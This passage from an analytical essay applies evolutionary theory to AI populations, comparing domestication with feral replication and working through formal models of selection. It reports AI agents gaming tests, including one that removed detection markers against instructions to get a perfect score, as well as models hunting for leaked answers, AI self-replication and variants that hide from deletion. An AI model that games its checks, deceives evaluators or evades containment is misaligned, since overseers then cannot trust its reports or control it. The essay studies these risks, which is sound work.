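$$f\,(1-m)>1.$$

If a prompt loses its extra line in one copy out of ten, selection can maintain that line only when $f$ is above about 1.11. For a persona that survives only half of the attempts to imitate it, $f$ must be above 2. Selection therefore has to be very strong to maintain anything that people copy so badly, though a chatbot's personality may still be "spreading" in some loose sense.

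### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's conditions put bacteria, car designs and AI agents in the same class, which is not much help to someone who wants to know what to expect from the agents. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a space of several dimensions. He calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a *Darwinian population*. Paradigm cases can produce new and complex adaptations. Minimal cases satisfy Lewontin's conditions and may do nothing more interesting, and marginal cases only come close to satisfying them. The main dimensions are these:

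- How faithfully offspring resemble their parents. If fidelity is too low, improvements vanish, and if it is perfect, nothing new appears.
- How much variation there is.
- How far one individual's reproduction comes at the expense of another's. The customer-service fleet has a fixed size, so each extra copy of one prompt displaces a copy of some other. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends this kind of competition as a core attribute of the paradigm cases.
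- How smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in design make small changes in fitness.
- How far differences in fitness come from the individuals' own features. An assistant that spreads because a phone maker installs it by default scores low here, however good it is.

Godfrey-Smith also asks how reproduction itself works, for instance whether a few cells specialize in it, as eggs and sperm do.

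Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that AI development is far from the paradigm cases. Living things inherit mostly from one or two parents, which keeps their lineages largely separate, whereas AI lineages mix because companies borrow from one another, especially where models are open. Natural evolution mostly takes small steps, but engineers can discard a design and start again. The source of variation in AI is also unclear. In living cells, variation begins with copying errors, which repair mechanisms reduce to fewer than one per ten billion base pairs in each generation. Digital copying can be so exact that nearly all useful variation would have to come from someone's edits.

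Tangled lineages matter less than the other two departures. Bacteria often swap genes across lineages, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and antibiotic resistance spreads quickly among them partly for that reason. Such borrowing makes it harder to tell which agent is outcompeting the others, but a trait that moves between lineages can spread faster than one passed only to descendants. Wholesale redesign matters more because it can erase in a day whatever selection had built up.

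Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Boudry and Friederich add the dimension they care about most, the degree to which intelligent agents direct the process. Agents can direct which variants appear, as aircraft designers do when they use aerodynamics to rule out bad wings before building them. They can also direct which variants survive. Boudry and Friederich consider the choice of survivors more consequential, because a careful breeder can produce a docile animal from entirely random mutations. The more foresight goes into either step, the less Darwinian the process is, even though it still satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions.

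### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. Biologists most often distinguish domesticated animals from others by who controls their reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated by that test, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals go feral if they escape and breed on their own, and AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. Boudry and Friederich observe that GPT-5 came about because people decided what to build, approve and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild against other models and made slightly different copies of itself.

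A domesticated AI population can still be dangerous. If an army breeds AI for lethality, the army controls its reproduction and the result is lethal. If we know who controls reproduction, we know whose wishes the traits will reflect, but we have to examine those wishes separately.

The biology of domestication is also more complicated than the comparison with AI assumes. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) write in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species emerged from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. If so, a species' tameness does not by itself prove that somebody controlled its breeding. The argument about AI can still hold, because it requires only that control over copying affects which traits spread.

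Boudry and Friederich also consider industries where competition might have been expected to reduce safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for market share, because passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it, and accidents were expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced. These cases refute the claim that competition always erodes safety. But airline passengers are themselves at risk in a crash, and crashes are widely reported, whereas the buyer of an AI agent may never learn about the harm it does to somebody else. Regulators also can't list the ways a general-purpose system might fail as they can for a reactor. Boudry and Friederich concede that the breadth of these systems makes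 their failures harder to list, but they don't see why it would favor selfishness in particular.

Selection also acts on different things here than in biology. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, points out that every intelligence we had known before arose through biological evolution, which shaped our intuitions about intelligence. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score, rather than making organisms compete to survive. Heylighen compares reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, to evolution by trial and error in which the responses are what survive or disappear. This process favors a disposition to avoid being shut down only if that disposition improves the score.

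From this and from the market for AI, Heylighen concludes that AI is selected for usefulness and therefore for submission, which he calls the opposite of selfishness. He thinks the real danger is flattery, and cites people who became paranoid or took their own lives after a chatbot encouraged their delusions. His account fits chatbots that answer one user at a time, but it fits less well when the user wants something that requires persistence. A company that buys an agent to keep its servers running will prefer one that restarts itself after a failure, so selection for usefulness can favor a modest kind of self-preservation. Heylighen says that an AI whose power failed would do nothing to restore it, but whether it would depends on what people have asked it to do.

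Boudry and Friederich add that even feral AI might not evolve blindly, because sufficiently intelligent systems could plan their own successors. They see no reason why a superintelligence would submit to such a bumbling process. *Evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that selection is a physical process that happens to whatever gets copied, as well as an algorithm that someone can choose to run on a computer. If two planners design their successors differently and one design leaves more copies, that design becomes common, whether or not either planner approves of evolution. Planning ahead prevents selection among planners only if one planner controls all the others or if they agree on what to copy.

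### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS in April 2026. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a *breeder setting*, people set the criteria for success and control which systems are copied. In an *ecosystem setting*, systems are copied without human control and success depends on the open environment. Boudry equates this distinction with his own between domestication and going feral.

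The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on coding benchmarks to decide whether to keep it. Since the agents write code, a better agent may also be better at producing its successors. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Parasitic programs evolved there without anyone designing them.

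| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An agent's code | A short self-copying program |
| Source of variation | A language model rewrites the code | Random errors |
| What success consists of | High scores on benchmarks that people chose | Getting memory and processor time |
| Who carries out the copying | A central program | Each program copies itself |
| Can people stop it? | Yes | Yes |

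This contrast follows the distinction in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) between research on evolutionary algorithms and research on self-replicators. An evolutionary algorithm selects centrally, in synchronized generations, and keeps the population at a fixed size. Self-replicators persist or disappear without central selection. Those that last longer tend to copy themselves more often, and the whole population may go extinct.

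Müller, Steels and Szathmáry present the Darwin Gödel Machine as a technique that is moving closer to the ecosystem setting. Boudry objects that people still determine which agents reproduce, because the agents succeed by fixing software bugs and solving coding exercises in test suites that people selected. That classification is correct, but the machine automates everything except the standard of success, which someone could replace. With a small change to the code, the program could keep whichever agents earned the most money online, and its designers would no longer know what they were selecting for.

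The last row of the table matters because setting the standard for success and being able to stop the copying are different kinds of control, and a population can be subject to one without the other. Tierra's programs succeed by an emergent standard, but they can't leave the computer, and its owner can turn it off. The customer-service company formally has both kinds of control, since its engineers wrote the rule that rewards long conversations and could halt the scheduler. But nobody looks at what the rule favors. This resembles what Darwin called "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed simply by keeping the animals they like best, with no plan to change it. Boudry and Friederich mention it as Darwin's bridge between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Much of the present-day selection among AI agents probably also falls between the two.

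### Many selectors

According to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, the comparison with domestication assumes centralized control that often doesn't exist. They think the situation looks more like ecology than husbandry when anyone can download a model's weights or an agent template, because copying is then easy and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what spreads.

Boudry answers that selection by many people acting separately is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of people making their own choices, often without thinking about it, rather than from a central program. He adds that varied tastes should make AI less likely to converge on one type, selfish or otherwise, just as dogs have diversified.

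That works for traits on which tastes differ. Suppose that many people copy agents from one shared pool, and that half of them copy joking agents 20 percent more often than serious ones while the other half copy them 20 percent less often. The preferences cancel, and joking agents have no advantage overall. Now suppose that some agents list themselves in more directories, so that everyone is 2 percent more likely to come across them and copy them. After 100 rounds their numbers relative to the rest have grown by a factor of

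$$1.02^{100}\approx7.2,$$

which takes them from 10 percent of the pool to about 45 percent. Diverse selectors cancel one another's tastes but not a shared bias, and ease of being found and copied is exactly the kind of bias that they are likely to share. None of them need have wanted it. So the number of selectors does not decide between ecology and husbandry. One would have to find out which traits help an agent with nearly all of them.

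Selection also happens at several stages. A developer may select for docility, while a platform later selects for engagement or for evading filters, and criminals select for skill at attacking computers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that the later stages can bring back traits that the first one removed. Fitness multiplies across stages, so a trait can spread even if a developer releases half as many agents with it as without it, provided that later users copy the agents that have it more than twice as often as those that don't. Boudry again blames the people doing the selecting, as he does with tobacco companies, and he may well be right. But whether the last selector was malicious or careless doesn't affect a forecast of which traits will become common.

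### Can breeders see what they are breeding?

Müller and colleagues worry in their reply that tests of outward behavior will miss rare catastrophic failures. If an agent passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95 percent confidence. After ten thousand clean tests, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses, and it could be higher if the tests don't resemble the uses.

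Breeders long faced the same limit, and Boudry and Friederich mention new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Some breeders still irradiate genes and keep whatever looks useful. These experiments were risky because the breeders didn't understand the mechanism, but selection wasn't blind, since they knew what they wanted. But judging by appearances can steer selection in a bad direction. *African swine fever control in the context of endemic persistence* describes farms in Vietnam that remove pigs when they look ill, often without a laboratory test. This removes virus strains that cause severe illness early on, which gives an advantage to strains with mild or delayed symptoms. Developers who withdraw only the AI systems that visibly misbehave could similarly favor hidden misbehavior, if it is heritable and the systems with it get copied.

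Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that deception and hidden triggers already survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry attributes most apparent deception to the models' ability to continue a story, so a model given a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do. He says a Darwinian explanation would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, whereas AI companies respond to deception by training against it. The reply to Boudry concedes nothing about how common deception is, but points out that deception gives an AI leverage over people wherever it came from, and that this leverage could help the AI replicate. Both points can be true, because selection could act on deception even if a model first learned it from novels rather than evolving it.

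A related dispute is whether selecting AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. A figure from *Evolvable AI*, reproduced in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, shows farm animals whose breeders select for traits that don't affect control. For example, breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at opening gates. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this closes the gap in capacity that lets people stay in charge. Boudry denies that a desire to escape comes with cognitive capacity, again citing chess programs. He thinks the desire would arise only if someone programmed it in or thousands of generations of blind selection produced it.

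The Price equation makes this disagreement more exact. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate agents, of which 100 tend to work around restrictions, and keeps the 500 that score highest on a benchmark. If 50 of the 100 are in the top half, their share stays at 10 percent. If 70 are, it rises to 14 percent, although nobody selected for it. If only 30 are, it falls to 6 percent. We can't infer from chess programs or cows which of these is true for coding agents, but a developer could find out by counting. The share can rise without any agent wanting to escape, which is a weakness in Boudry's answer. It is just as possible that more capable agents understand restrictions better and respect them more, in which case selecting for capability would help people keep control.

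### Containment that breeds resistance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that unless attempts to control evolving AI are completely effective, they will select for systems that can get around them, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and recalls the sorcerer's apprentice, who splits an enchanted broom with an axe and ends up with two. In the Darwinian version, each blow also favors the brooms hardest to destroy.

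Suppose that a feral agent makes three copies of itself in each generation and then stops running, and that defenders delete 80 percent of the copies. Each agent leaves $3\times0.2=0.6$ surviving copies on average, so the population shrinks. Now suppose that a few variants can hide, and that defenders catch only half of their copies. These variants leave 1.5 surviving copies each, so they multiply, and their numbers grow relative to the ordinary agents by a factor of 2.5 per generation. If defenders delete 95 percent of the ordinary agents' copies but still catch only half of the hidden ones, that factor rises to 10, so better control of ordinary agents strengthens selection for hiding.

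But strong selection for resistance is harmless if no resistant variant ever appears. Starting from 1,000 ordinary agents with the 80 percent deletion rate, the total number of copies they make before dying out is about

$$\frac{3{,}000}{1-0.6}=7{,}500.$$

If one copy in 100,000 is good at hiding, the chance that one appears is about 7 percent. Starting from a million agents, we would expect 75 of them. If the deletion rate is below two thirds, the ordinary agents don't die out, and a resistant variant will eventually appear. So control doesn't have to be perfect, contrary to the warning. It has to start before resistant variants are common and be strong enough to make the population shrink. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of Boudry's essay, mentions smallpox as the only infectious disease that people have eradicated. It is discouraging that there is only one,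 but smallpox also shows that imperfect measures can achieve eradication.

A weak policy may be the worst kind. In bacteria, antibiotic doses more than 230 times too weak to stop growth can still favor resistant strains, according to *Consequences of benzalkonium chloride tolerance for selection dynamics*. Similarly, a filter that deletes one feral agent in a hundred would barely reduce their numbers, but would give any that evade it an advantage of about 1 percent. The calculation above also leaves out agents that plan, and an agent that can read about the filter doesn't have to wait for a chance mutation to evade it.

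### How bad, and how near

Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them, but he doesn't expect a catastrophe. The closest analogue he finds is computer viruses, and defenders have kept up with those for decades, even the ones that alter their own code. He thinks docile AI would help hunt down feral AI. He also notes that parasites and predators rarely wipe out the species they feed on, though he makes an exception for our own ancestors, who drove several species of large animals to extinction.

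Defenders have a reassuring record against malware, but we can learn little about evolution from it. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as marginal cases because the viruses copy themselves without mutation. Defenders have mostly been competing with human programmers, who need sleep, can be arrested and may lose interest. A better reason for calm comes from a reader of Boudry's essay, who noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them because their ancestors were pets. AI that escaped would also start with the traits its developers had trained into it, and selection would need time to erode them. How much time would depend on how fast the AI copies itself and how easily it can rewrite itself.

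Others think an evolved system could do harm without being highly intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the behavior of mammals. Its press release also claims that an efficient self-replicator will eventually divert resources that people need to survive. This follows only if nothing else limits the replicator's growth. Rabies has existed for thousands of years without taking over the world's resources, and feral AI would have to compete with defenders and other AI for processors.

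*Evolvable AI* speaks of a possible "Wuhan moment". Boudry calls this overblown, because the coronavirus came from a lineage that had long been evolving in wild animals, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues reply that he misread the comparison. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, people knew the routes by which new diseases reach humans and could have regulated them more strictly, and they think the same is true of evolvable AI now. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, or spread by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but fear that the abilities make an ecosystem setting possible.

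This evidence is only part of what is needed to show that an AI population is evolving. An AI that copies itself once has shown that it can reproduce, but for a population to evolve, the copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and keep reproducing long enough for those differences to affect their numbers. According to Boudry, no agents were reproducing autonomously in the wild when he wrote.

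Müller and colleagues argue that we should act anyway. They quote the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They then go further than the declaration, dropping the condition that measures be cost-effective and saying that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. They also find it alarming that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's, but agreement among people who reason from the same theory is weak evidence about timing.

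Both sides agree that uncontrolled replication would be dangerous, even if the AI systems were well below human-level intelligence. Boudry supports safety measures against self-replicating AI and thinks that such agents should probably be banned outright. The two sides disagree about how close current methods are to producing an evolving population outside human control, and therefore about how much to restrict. A ban on agents that copy themselves would cost most AI companies little. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", in the words of the press release, which seems incompatible with models that anyone may download, modify and share.

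## Calculating what selection favors when people allocate the computing power

Even if people had complete control over AI reproduction, they would still have to decide which systems to copy, and those decisions would act as selection. Harris, of University College London's Institute of Neurology, modeled this case. In the model, AI systems design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each system's successors get.

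### A one-way walk on a tree

Mutations in DNA are roughly reversible, so a biological population can return to an earlier design. Programs that redesign themselves are very unlikely to return to one, because the space of possible designs is enormous: the number of programs that fit in one terabyte has more than two trillion digits. Harris therefore assumes that no lineage returns to an earlier program, and models evolution as a one-way walk on an infinite tree. Each program is a node, and its branches lead to the successors it might design.

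The model has two ingredients. The design probability $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that program $m$, if it produces a successor at all, produces program $n$. The fitness $f_m$ is the amount of computing power that people give to the successors of $m$. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ running in generation $t$, then

$$y_n(t+1)=\sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t).$$

People control $f$ but not $Q$. A program's code and the computer it runs on determine which successors it proposes, and people can only choose whether to run them.

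In the customer-service company, the scheduler copied prompts unchanged. Suppose instead that each agent writes its successor's prompt and the scheduler decides how many successors of each agent to run. The agents' writing habits are then $Q$ and the scheduler's rule is $f$. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in nearly the same way, since its agents can't edit the rule that picks the next parent. That rule favors agents with high benchmark scores, but also agents with few children so far. Harris's model doesn't include the preference for agents with few children.

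### The lineage exponent

Start with one unit of program $n$ and let $Z_n(s)$ be the total amount of its descendants $s$ generations later. Each generation multiplies this total by the average fitness of the descendants then running. The *lineage exponent* is the long-run growth factor per generation:

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty}Z_n(s)^{1/s}.$$

Suppose program A has fitness 1.5 and all its descendants have fitness 1.0, while program B has fitness 0.9 and all its descendants have fitness 1.1. After one generation, A's lineage leads by 1.5 to 0.9. B's lineage overtakes it in the seventh generation and keeps pulling away, because it grows by 10% per generation while A's stays the same size. The Price equation correctly gives A the advantage in the first generation, but it covers only one generation at a time.

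The exponent uses the ordinary mean of fitness within a generation and the geometric mean across generations. A lineage can therefore grow despite many failures within a generation if a few members do very well, but a bad generation sharply lowers its long-run growth. For example, a lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1.6 and 0.5 shrinks, because every two generations multiply its size by $1.6\times0.5=0.8$, even though the ordinary mean is 1.05.

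Harris proves that if one of two competing lineages has the higher exponent, its share of the population tends to 1. (Some lineages fluctuate too wildly to have an exponent, and for these he compares upper and lower bounds.) He also proves that a program's exponent is never higher than its ancestor's. The program's descendants are also descendants of its ancestor, so the ancestor's lineage grows at least as fast. Selection gradually removes the branches where the exponent has fallen.

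Harris illustrates this with a binary tree. The root program has fitness 1 and two equally likely successors, one fitter by 1/2 and one less fit by 1/2. Their successors differ from them by 1/4 in either direction, the next by 1/8, and so on. A program's exponent in this tree turns out to be the upper limit of its descendants' fitness, which is $f_n+2^{-t}$ for a program in generation $t$. The four programs of generation 2 look like this, with U for a step up and D for a step down:

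| Program | Fitness | Lineage exponent | Lineage's share in generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UU | 1.75 | 2.0 | 37.5% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 71.7% |
| UD | 1.25 | 1.5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 32.3% | 26.3% |
| DU | 0.75 | 1.0 | 12.5% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| DD | 0.25 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

UD is fitter than the root, and its lineage holds its share for a generation, but the lineage eventually dies out because the one step down limits its descendants' fitness to 1.5, while the lineage of UU can approach 2. No program ever reaches 2, but in the long run only the lineage that always steps up survives.

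In this tree, the fittest program of each generation also has the highest exponent, so keeping the best scorer also keeps the program with the highest exponent. Programs A and B show that the two can differ, and self-improving coding agents seem to lie somewhere in between. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) checked how well an agent's own benchmark score predicted the best score among its descendants. For two existing methods on two benchmarks, the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.44. An estimate that pooled the test results of an agent's descendants had correlations of 0.51 to 0.87. They then used this estimate to choose parents, and their best agent solved 34 of 60 tasks, against 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same budget of tests. The difference is small, and the best descendant's score isn't quite a growth rate, but the weak correlations are what one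 would expect from Harris's model. The lineage that produced the best agent in Zhang and colleagues' own run also contained two agents that scored worse than their parents.

Immediate fitness predicts long-term success better when offspring closely resemble their parents. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* (Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), more than 300 yeast strains competed for up to about 700 generations in several growth media. Every strain that still made up at least 1 percent of a population at the end had been in the top 5 percent for initial fitness in that medium. Which of these top strains won sometimes varied between replicates, apparently in part because of lucky mutations. A developer who selects on present performance may therefore be right to discard the weakest agents but still choose badly among the strongest. This risk is presumably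 greater for agents that redesign themselves than for yeast.

### When fitness falls and when it rises

Nothing so far guarantees that fitness will increase. In Harris's simplest counterexample, the tree is a single line in which each program has only one possible successor. Fitness along the line can follow any sequence, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on towards zero. Selection can't prevent this decline because there are no alternative successors.

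Adding variety doesn't necessarily help. If every program has two possible successors, one 90 percent as fit as itself and the other 80 percent, selection will favor the 90 percent line, but after ten generations even the best program will have only 35 percent of the original fitness. An AI might design a successor worse than itself because errors can accumulate or, as Harris notes, because a temporary loss could be a necessary step towards a later gain.

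Zhang and colleagues tested something close to the single line by running a version of their machine that kept no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code. One bad modification made later improvements harder, and this version did worse than the full machine, which could return to any agent in its archive. The full machine raised its score on a benchmark of real software problems from 20 to 50 percent.

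Harris considers two conditions that limit the damage. Under *preservation*, every program has at least some fixed probability $\eta$ of producing a successor that is as fit as itself or fitter, for example by proposing itself. If $f^*$ is the upper limit of fitness among reachable programs, the population's long-run growth factor is then at least $\eta f^*$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $f^*=2$, this lower bound is only 0.2. Average fitness may also keep oscillating forever.

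Under *locking*, every program has a probability of at least $\eta$ of producing an exact copy of itself that will only ever produce more exact copies. This is much stronger than merely having some chance of preserving itself in each generation. If that chance is 10 percent for a program with fitness 2, its line of exact copies is multiplied by $0.1\times2=0.2$ each generation, so it shrinks. With locking, the 10 percent chance applies only once, when the first locked copy is produced, and the line doubles in every generation after that.

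With locking and a finite $f^*$, Harris proves that average fitness converges to $f^*$, and that almost the whole population eventually has a fitness close to it. The proof runs as follows:

1. Pick a threshold $a$ just below $f^*$, but above $(1-\eta)f^*$. With $f^*=2$ and $\eta=0.1$, for example, $a$ could be 1.9.
2. Put all locked programs with fitness above $a$ into a group $H$, and everything else into a group $U$. Nothing ever moves from $H$ back to $U$, because locked programs only copy themselves.
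3. $H$ contains at least one locked line, and that line grows by a factor of more than $a$ per generation.
4. $U$ grows by a factor of at most $a$. Its members with fitness up to $a$ can't contribute more than that. An unlocked member with higher fitness loses at least a fraction $\eta$ of its successors to $H$, so it leaves at most $(1-\eta)f^*$ in $U$, which is 1.8 in the example.
5. $H$ therefore outgrows $U$ and takes over. Since this works for every threshold up to $f^*$, average fitness must approach $f^*$.

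The theorem does not show how long high fitness takes to spread. If a locked line with fitness 2 starts out a thousand times smaller than one with fitness 1.9, it needs about 135 generations to catch up. The guarantee also has a drawback, since the locked programs take over along with high fitness, and eventually nearly every running program has stopped designing anything new.

The guarantee also disappears if fitness has no upper limit. For example, each unlocked program in a line could be so much fitter than the last that its successors vastly outnumber all the locked copies made before. If 10 percent of each program's successors are locked copies, 1 percent are the next and still fitter design, and 89 percent are worthless, then almost 89 percent of the population can be worthless in every generation, even while average fitness grows without limit. Harris shows that with locking and unlimited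 fitness, the average must reach arbitrarily high values, but it is an open question whether it can keep falling back to low ones. People could avoid this case by capping how much computing power any program's successors get.

### High fitness and usefulness

Fitness measures what people reward, which may not be usefulness. Harris lets $\mu(f)$ stand for the average usefulness of programs with fitness $f$. If this function is continuous and bounded, then under the conditions of the theorem the population's expected usefulness converges to $\mu(f^*)$, the average usefulness of programs at the top of the fitness scale, which may be good or bad. People will have estimated $\mu$ from weaker programs, and the relation may not hold for the ones that selection eventually favors.

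Rare disasters are a separate problem because they can make average usefulness negative even when almost every program is useful. If a typical program contributes 1 unit of benefit but one in a million does 10 million units of harm, the average is about $1-10=-9$. If the possible harm has no limit, expected usefulness can fall to minus infinity even while the population converges on the highest fitness.

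### Why deceiving evaluators gets selected

Harris's result about deception covers a particular way in which fitness and usefulness can come apart. Suppose that each program has a capability $c$ and a way of deceiving its evaluators $d$, and that people's allocation of computing power reflects both:

$$f=f_C(c)+f_D(d).$$

Here $f_D$ is the extra computing power that a program's successors get because the program misled somebody, intentionally or not. Harris assumes that the two traits evolve independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors.

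Let $f_C^*$ and $f_D^*$ be the upper limits of the two contributions among reachable programs. Because the traits evolve independently, programs can combine the best of both, so the upper limit of total fitness is $f^*=f_C^*+f_D^*$. With locking and bounded fitness, average total fitness converges to this limit. Writing averages with bars, we get

$$\left(f_C^*-\bar f_C\right)+\left(f_D^*-\bar f_D\right)\to0.$$

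Neither bracket can be negative, so both must go to zero. Selection drives capability and deception to their reachable maximum together.

In an invented example, low capability contributes 1.0 to a program's fitness, high capability contributes 1.4, and deception adds 0.2. All copies are exact, and one program in ten is deceptive at the start.

| Program type | Fitness | Share at start | After 10 generations | After 30 generations |
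|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable, honest | 1.0 | 45% | 2.3% | under 0.1% |
| Less capable, deceptive | 1.2 | 5% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |
| More capable, honest | 1.4 | 45% | 67.5% | 14.1% |
| More capable, deceptive | 1.6 | 5% | 28.5% | 85.9% |

After ten generations, the share of deceptive programs has tripled. The company would still have good reason to be pleased, because most programs are honest and the share of highly capable ones has risen from 50 to 96 percent. Once the programs hardly differ in capability, almost all the remaining selection is for deception.

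Making evaluators harder to fool slows this down without stopping it. Among the highly capable programs, the deceptive ones catch up with the honest ones after about 17 generations. If deception added only 0.02 to fitness instead of 0.2, catching up would take about 155 generations. That could still be quick for software, although a company would have more time to notice.

The result depends more on the assumption that the two contributions are independent than on the choice to add them. Multiplying them would give the same winner, as long as both are positive. But if deception took up capacity, so that a deceptive program got only 1.1 from its capability and had a total fitness of 1.3, the honest and capable programs would win with 1.4. The theorem also assumes that deception always raises fitness and that evaluators never learn. Penalizing detected deception would change the result, though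 it can also favor programs that only appear to comply.

### Would objective tasks help?

Harris provisionally concludes from this that people should allocate computing power by performance on well-defined tasks with automatic scoring. There would then be no human evaluator to deceive, so selection for deceiving one would stop. He acknowledges that programs could still game the tasks.

The same theorem shows how serious that concession is. If we replace $f_D$ with $f_G$, the extra score that a program gets by gaming the test, the algebra doesn't change, so under the same assumptions selection drives capability and gaming to their maximum together. The customer-service scheduler already used an objective criterion, conversation time, and the extra line in the prompt spread by exploiting it.

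Zhang and colleagues found a real case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop a language model from inventing the results of tools it had never run. Their scoring program detected invented results using special markers that the agent's code recorded whenever a tool really ran. After only two modifications, one agent got a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, against instructions, so the program could no longer detect invented results. The best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and cheating was more common when they didn't. Removing the markers would also have misled anyone who trusted the score, so an agent can deceive people by gaming a test they rely on.

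Objective scoring may also teach models to keep trying to cheat after the opportunity is gone. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models hard problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for it, for example by searching a project's history for the official fix. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answer did leak. In a self-improving system, the cheating may become part of the code that successors inherit. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that such changes can build up over many rounds and are therefore a different problem from an agent that cheats once.

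Gaming is not inevitable, though. Models in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) exploited flaws in their tasks at rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), cheating declined along a lineage selected by numerical grade. On 38 test cases of a kind not used in the selection, the original agent cheated 55 percent of the time, a later one 39 percent and a still later one 32 percent. The drop is only about nine cases, and the researchers don't know which changes caused it. But it shows that cheating on other kinds of tasks can fall while agents are selected on a number. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only where gaming raises the score that people select on.

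Harris's advice is therefore most useful for tasks whose results are hard to fake, such as a mathematical proof that a separate program checks, and less useful when people want something they can't score automatically, such as tactful advice. An objective test can also end selection for deceiving people without selecting against it. If some programs already deceive people for other reasons and the test ignores this, the design probabilities will determine whether their successors do too.

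### What the model leaves out

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. The most immediate simplification is that programs can't merge or borrow code. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a system, Group Evolving-Agents, that combines different branches of the tree. With such mixing, a trait can outlive the lineage it came from, so it can persist despite a low lineage exponent.

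The model also has no communication, coalitions or strategy. A program's design probabilities are fixed, so it can't study its rivals or its evaluators and design a successor accordingly. *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (2025) instead starts from "strategic replicators", lineages that control a budget of resources and choose how to reproduce by calculating what serves their goals. If AI systems behaved like this, they could calculate that deception would serve their goals and adopt it without selection first having to make it common.

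People can't respond in Harris's model either, because a program's fitness never changes, whereas real developers revise their tests when they find that agents are exploiting them. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) goes further and lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, using an outside standard to decide which evaluators to adopt. A locked copy that was the best under last year's test may do badly under this year's, and Harris's convergence theorem doesn't cover that case.

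The equations also leave out chance, because they treat the population as infinitely large. Suppose a new design starts with one copy, and each copy leaves a random number of successors that follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2. The lineage then has a 69 percent chance of dying out, even though its exponent is above 1.

Finally, Harris assumes that people control the computing power. Because the equations don't depend on what determines fitness, they would still work if AI systems copied themselves onto computers they had broken into. But people could no longer choose objective tasks or cap anyone's share, and $f$ would measure how well a program acquires and keeps computers.

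## Calculating when selection favors AI that helps people

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people in order to reproduce. Lo and Zhao built a model to find out when such dependence is enough to produce kind treatment. In Harris's model, people allocate computing power by a fixed rule. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems can become less dependent on people, and the number of people and their habits change along with the AI population.

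The individual in the model is an instance, the computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model. Instances with the same inherited policy, such as the members of a model family, form a lineage. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment that lasts three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

In each generation, an instance is either *aligned* or *self-directed*. An aligned instance spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work. A self-directed instance puts all its resources into making more copies. The two terms describe only behavior. Successors inherit a probability of acting in the aligned way. In a large lineage, this probability is also the fraction of instances that do so, which Lo and Zhao call the *aligned share*.

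### Why shared benefits don't help the lineage that provides them

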